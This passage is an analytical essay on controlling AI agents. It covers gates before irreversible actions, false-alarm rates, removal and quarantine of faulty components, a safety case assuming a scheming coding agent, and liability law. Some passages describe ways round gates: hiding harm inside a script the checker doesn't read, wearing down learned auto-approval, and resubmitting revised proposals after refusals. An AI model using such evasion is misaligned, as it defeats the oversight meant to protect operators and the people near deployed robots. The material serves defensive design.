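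If a snapshot costs 0.5 and reduces the loss from 60 to 5, acting at once is worth 6.5, slightly more than waiting. Before paying for a gate, a company should check whether it can make the action reversible.

Real checks make mistakes. If this one catches 95 per cent of harmful actions and wrongly stops 2 per cent of sound ones, waiting is worth

0.8 × 0.98 × 10 − 0.2 × 0.05 × 60 − 2 = 5.24

That is still far better than acting at once. The result depends much more on whether the company learns anything at all. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, point out that the 1974 paper by Arrow and Fisher assumed information would arrive over time whether or not anyone acted. If the shop can find out whether a matching rule is sound only by using it, then holding the rule back costs 2 and the shop learns nothing. A staged release suits that situation better, because the shop learns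 from a few customers before putting the rest at risk.

The case for waiting is also clearest for all-or-nothing choices, such as whether to delete a table. When the choice is how much to do, economists have found that expecting to learn more later isn't always a reason to do less now.

### Checking code before the merge

A gate can also answer the objection that removal comes too late. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) works through an example safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. In the example, a fictional company, RobotCorp, wants an AI agent to write code for robots that work beside people. The most developed part of the safety case assumes that the agent may be scheming, which means secretly pursuing aims the company doesn't share.

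RobotCorp plans to take the agent down once it confirms any scheming, but harmful code may already have reached a robot by then. Barrett and colleagues reply that the company should check the code before merging it into the product. The delay that matters is then the time the checks take, and the code can't do harm in a product during that time.

Some faults will be found only after a merge, and for these the take-down includes a quarantine. The company traces everything the agent has contributed since the last version known to be clean, removes it from every build and holds it until someone has rechecked it. The company can do this without first finding the faulty step, but it needs complete records of who wrote what and must know which version was clean. In the shop, where five components contribute to each change, an engineer who wasn't sure which one was at fault would have to quarantine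 the work of all five.

The checks don't require a reviewer to be cleverer than the agent. Every change must match an approved requirement. Several different tools test it on systems the agent can't alter, and another analysis searches the agent's whole history for harm spread over several changes. Two people review anything relevant to safety, at first without seeing the agent's explanation, which might sway them. If RobotCorp changes the model, its surrounding software or its permissions, the agent may only propose code until it passes the tests again.

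Barrett and colleagues concede that taking the agent down is not enough for robots that customers already have. RobotCorp would have to audit the shipped software and perhaps recall products. Meanwhile, it would rely on the robots' physical limits, which no code can override.

The safety case is still a plan with little evidence. Most of its entries for test results read "to be gathered", and it supports a decision about whether to fund more work, not whether to deploy the agent. It also lists ways the gate could fail: the tools may all miss the same defects, a sufficiently obscure change may get past both reviewers, and there is no established practice for analysing an agent's whole history.

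### Twenty false alarms a day

Harmful actions are usually rare, so even an accurate gate stops mostly harmless ones. Suppose a large pipeline takes 1,000 irreversible actions a day and one of them is harmful. A gate that catches 95 per cent of harmful actions and wrongly stops 2 per cent of the others produces

- 999 × 0.02 ≈ 20 false alarms a day
- 1 × 0.05 = 0.05 missed harms a day, or one every 20 days on average

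Only about one alarm in 22 is real. If a person spends ten minutes on each, the alarms take up three and a half hours a day. With so much time going to false alarms, approvers are likely to start clicking "approve" without looking closely.

| Arrangement | False alarms a day | Average time between missed harms |
|---|---|---|
| No gate | 0 | 1 day |
| One gate | 20 | 20 days |
| One gate, and tired approvers pass one real alarm in five | 20 | 4 days |
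| One gate, and one harmful action in ten skips it because of a wrong label | 20 | 7 days |
| Two gates that make independent mistakes | 40 | 400 days |
| Two gates that miss the same harms | 20 to 40 | 20 days |

The people and labels around the gate can matter more than its accuracy. A second gate helps a lot if its mistakes are independent of the first one's, but two checks built on similar language models may give results close to those in the last row. RobotCorp's safety case therefore calls for measuring whether its tools miss the same defects.

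At the false alarm rate of Parallax's strictest setting, the pipeline would stop about 360 legitimate actions a day. Fokou expects people to switch off a safeguard that interrupts them too often, as many did with overzealous antivirus software. He suggests that the system could learn which actions a user always approves and stop requiring approval for them. But he warns that an attacker could exploit this by sending harmless requests until the system stopped requiring approval for harmful ones.

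Actions are easy to mislabel because the same action can be reversible in one situation and irreversible in another. MemTX gives each tool a fixed label, even though a refund that someone can cancel in the morning may have settled by the afternoon. Kang and colleagues warn that the gate in POLAR may wrongly approve an action if its list includes a way to undo the action but omits an irreversible side effect. An engineer who isn't sure of a label can treat the action as irreversible, but this will cause more false alarms.

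### Harms that a reviewer can't recognise

A gate also depends on a person or tool recognising the harm in a proposed action. This is easy when the deployer tries to delete the only copy of a table. It is harder when the deployer tries to merge two accounts with the same name and postcode, because a reviewer who knows only that will probably approve. Harm is even harder to spot in a long program. Parallax checks the command that runs a script but doesn't read the script, so an agent could put the harmful part there.

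Opacity becomes a problem again when the action alone doesn't give a reviewer enough to decide. The reviewer would then like to know why the coder believes that two accounts belong to one person, but can't rely on the coder's own explanation. RobotCorp withholds the agent's explanation at first for much the same reason.

The company can often make the action easier to judge instead. It could require each proposed merge to show both dates of birth, or run the merges on a copy of the database and have somebody inspect the results. These measures work for the kinds of mistakes people have anticipated. For other mistakes, the company has to rely on controls that don't require anyone to recognise the harm, such as permissions, snapshots and caps on the number of actions. For example, a cap of 500 merges limits the damage even if every reviewer would have approved the wrong merges.

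### Liability and safety regulation

Lawmakers face a similar choice between acting before and after harm. Liability makes people pay for harm they have caused, while safety regulation sets rules they must follow beforehand. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the economist Steven Shavell identified four conditions that determine which works better.

| Condition | Favours liability | Favours regulation |
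|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the risk | People who carry out the activity know more than the regulator | The regulator knows at least as much |
| Ability to pay | They could pay for all the harm | The harm could exceed what they own |
| Chance of a lawsuit | Victims can tell who harmed them and sue | The harm is spread out, appears late or is hard to trace |
| Administrative cost | Harm is rare, so there are few cases to settle | Checking is cheap |

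Removal resembles liability in that it acts only after something has gone wrong, and the conditions for choosing between liability and regulation carry over fairly well. Prior control is better when one action could ruin the company, or when nobody is likely to trace a failure to its source. Removal is better when failures are small and rare, because a gate costs money every day, or when nobody can say beforehand which actions will turn out badly. Shavell concluded that society should generally use liability and regulation together, and combining removal with prior control seems right for a pipeline too.

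Liability works largely because people take care to avoid paying damages, but the threat of removal doesn't make a component without memory more careful. The companies that build and run components do respond to the threat of lawsuits, provided victims can prove their case.

The European Union's Product Liability Directive of 2024 makes that easier. It treats software, including AI, as a product and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Somebody injured by one of RobotCorp's robots would normally have to prove that the robot was defective and that the defect caused the injury. But the directive requires courts to presume a defect if the manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence, if the product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of injury, or if it obviously malfunctions in ordinary use. Once a defect is established, courts must also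 presume that it caused any damage of the kind it typically causes.

A further presumption applies when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure. The victim then only has to show that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions.

A court can therefore decide who pays for an unexplained failure without finding out which component caused it. This helps the victim, but RobotCorp still won't know what to replace, and money may not make up for a serious injury. The directive gives manufacturers a reason to keep good records, since they may need them to rebut a presumption. It also links the two kinds of control, because a company that ignores a safety rule beforehand is easier to sue afterwards.

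### How gates and removal help each other

Past failures are one of the best sources of rules for a gate. After the faulty merges, the shop could block any merge between accounts with different dates of birth. The engineer can write that rule knowing what the harmful merges looked like, without knowing which component caused them. Learning from a failure can therefore be easier than attributing it, and the new rule applies to any component that later attempts such a merge.

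Fokou's first set of rules for Parallax left certain password files and system folders unprotected. When tests exposed the gaps, he added rules for those locations and 17 patterns for dangerous commands, without changing the program that enforces the rules. But rules accumulate, and each one can block legitimate work, so somebody has to review them from time to time and remove those that are no longer worth keeping.

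Gates also help with removal, because a blocked action provides a warning without causing harm. If the coder's proposals start failing the check on dates of birth after an update, the engineer can restore the old coder before any accounts are merged. If a gate catches 95 per cent of harmful actions, those attempts produce warnings instead of harm, although someone still has to separate the real warnings from false alarms.

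A gate also needs to be backed by removal, because a faulty component left in service will keep proposing harmful actions. If the gate misses each one with a probability of 5 per cent, the chance that at least one of 14 gets through is slightly over half. A component that can revise its proposal after each refusal may need fewer attempts, as MemTX's trouble with resubmitted notes suggests. The same gate gives much more protection if overseers replace the component after the second or third blocked attempt.

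A company can't wait to learn from a failure if the first one would destroy it. It has to base its rules against that kind of harm on other evidence, such as other companies' accidents or deliberate attacks on a test system, like those OpenAI ran against its own research environments during its September pause.
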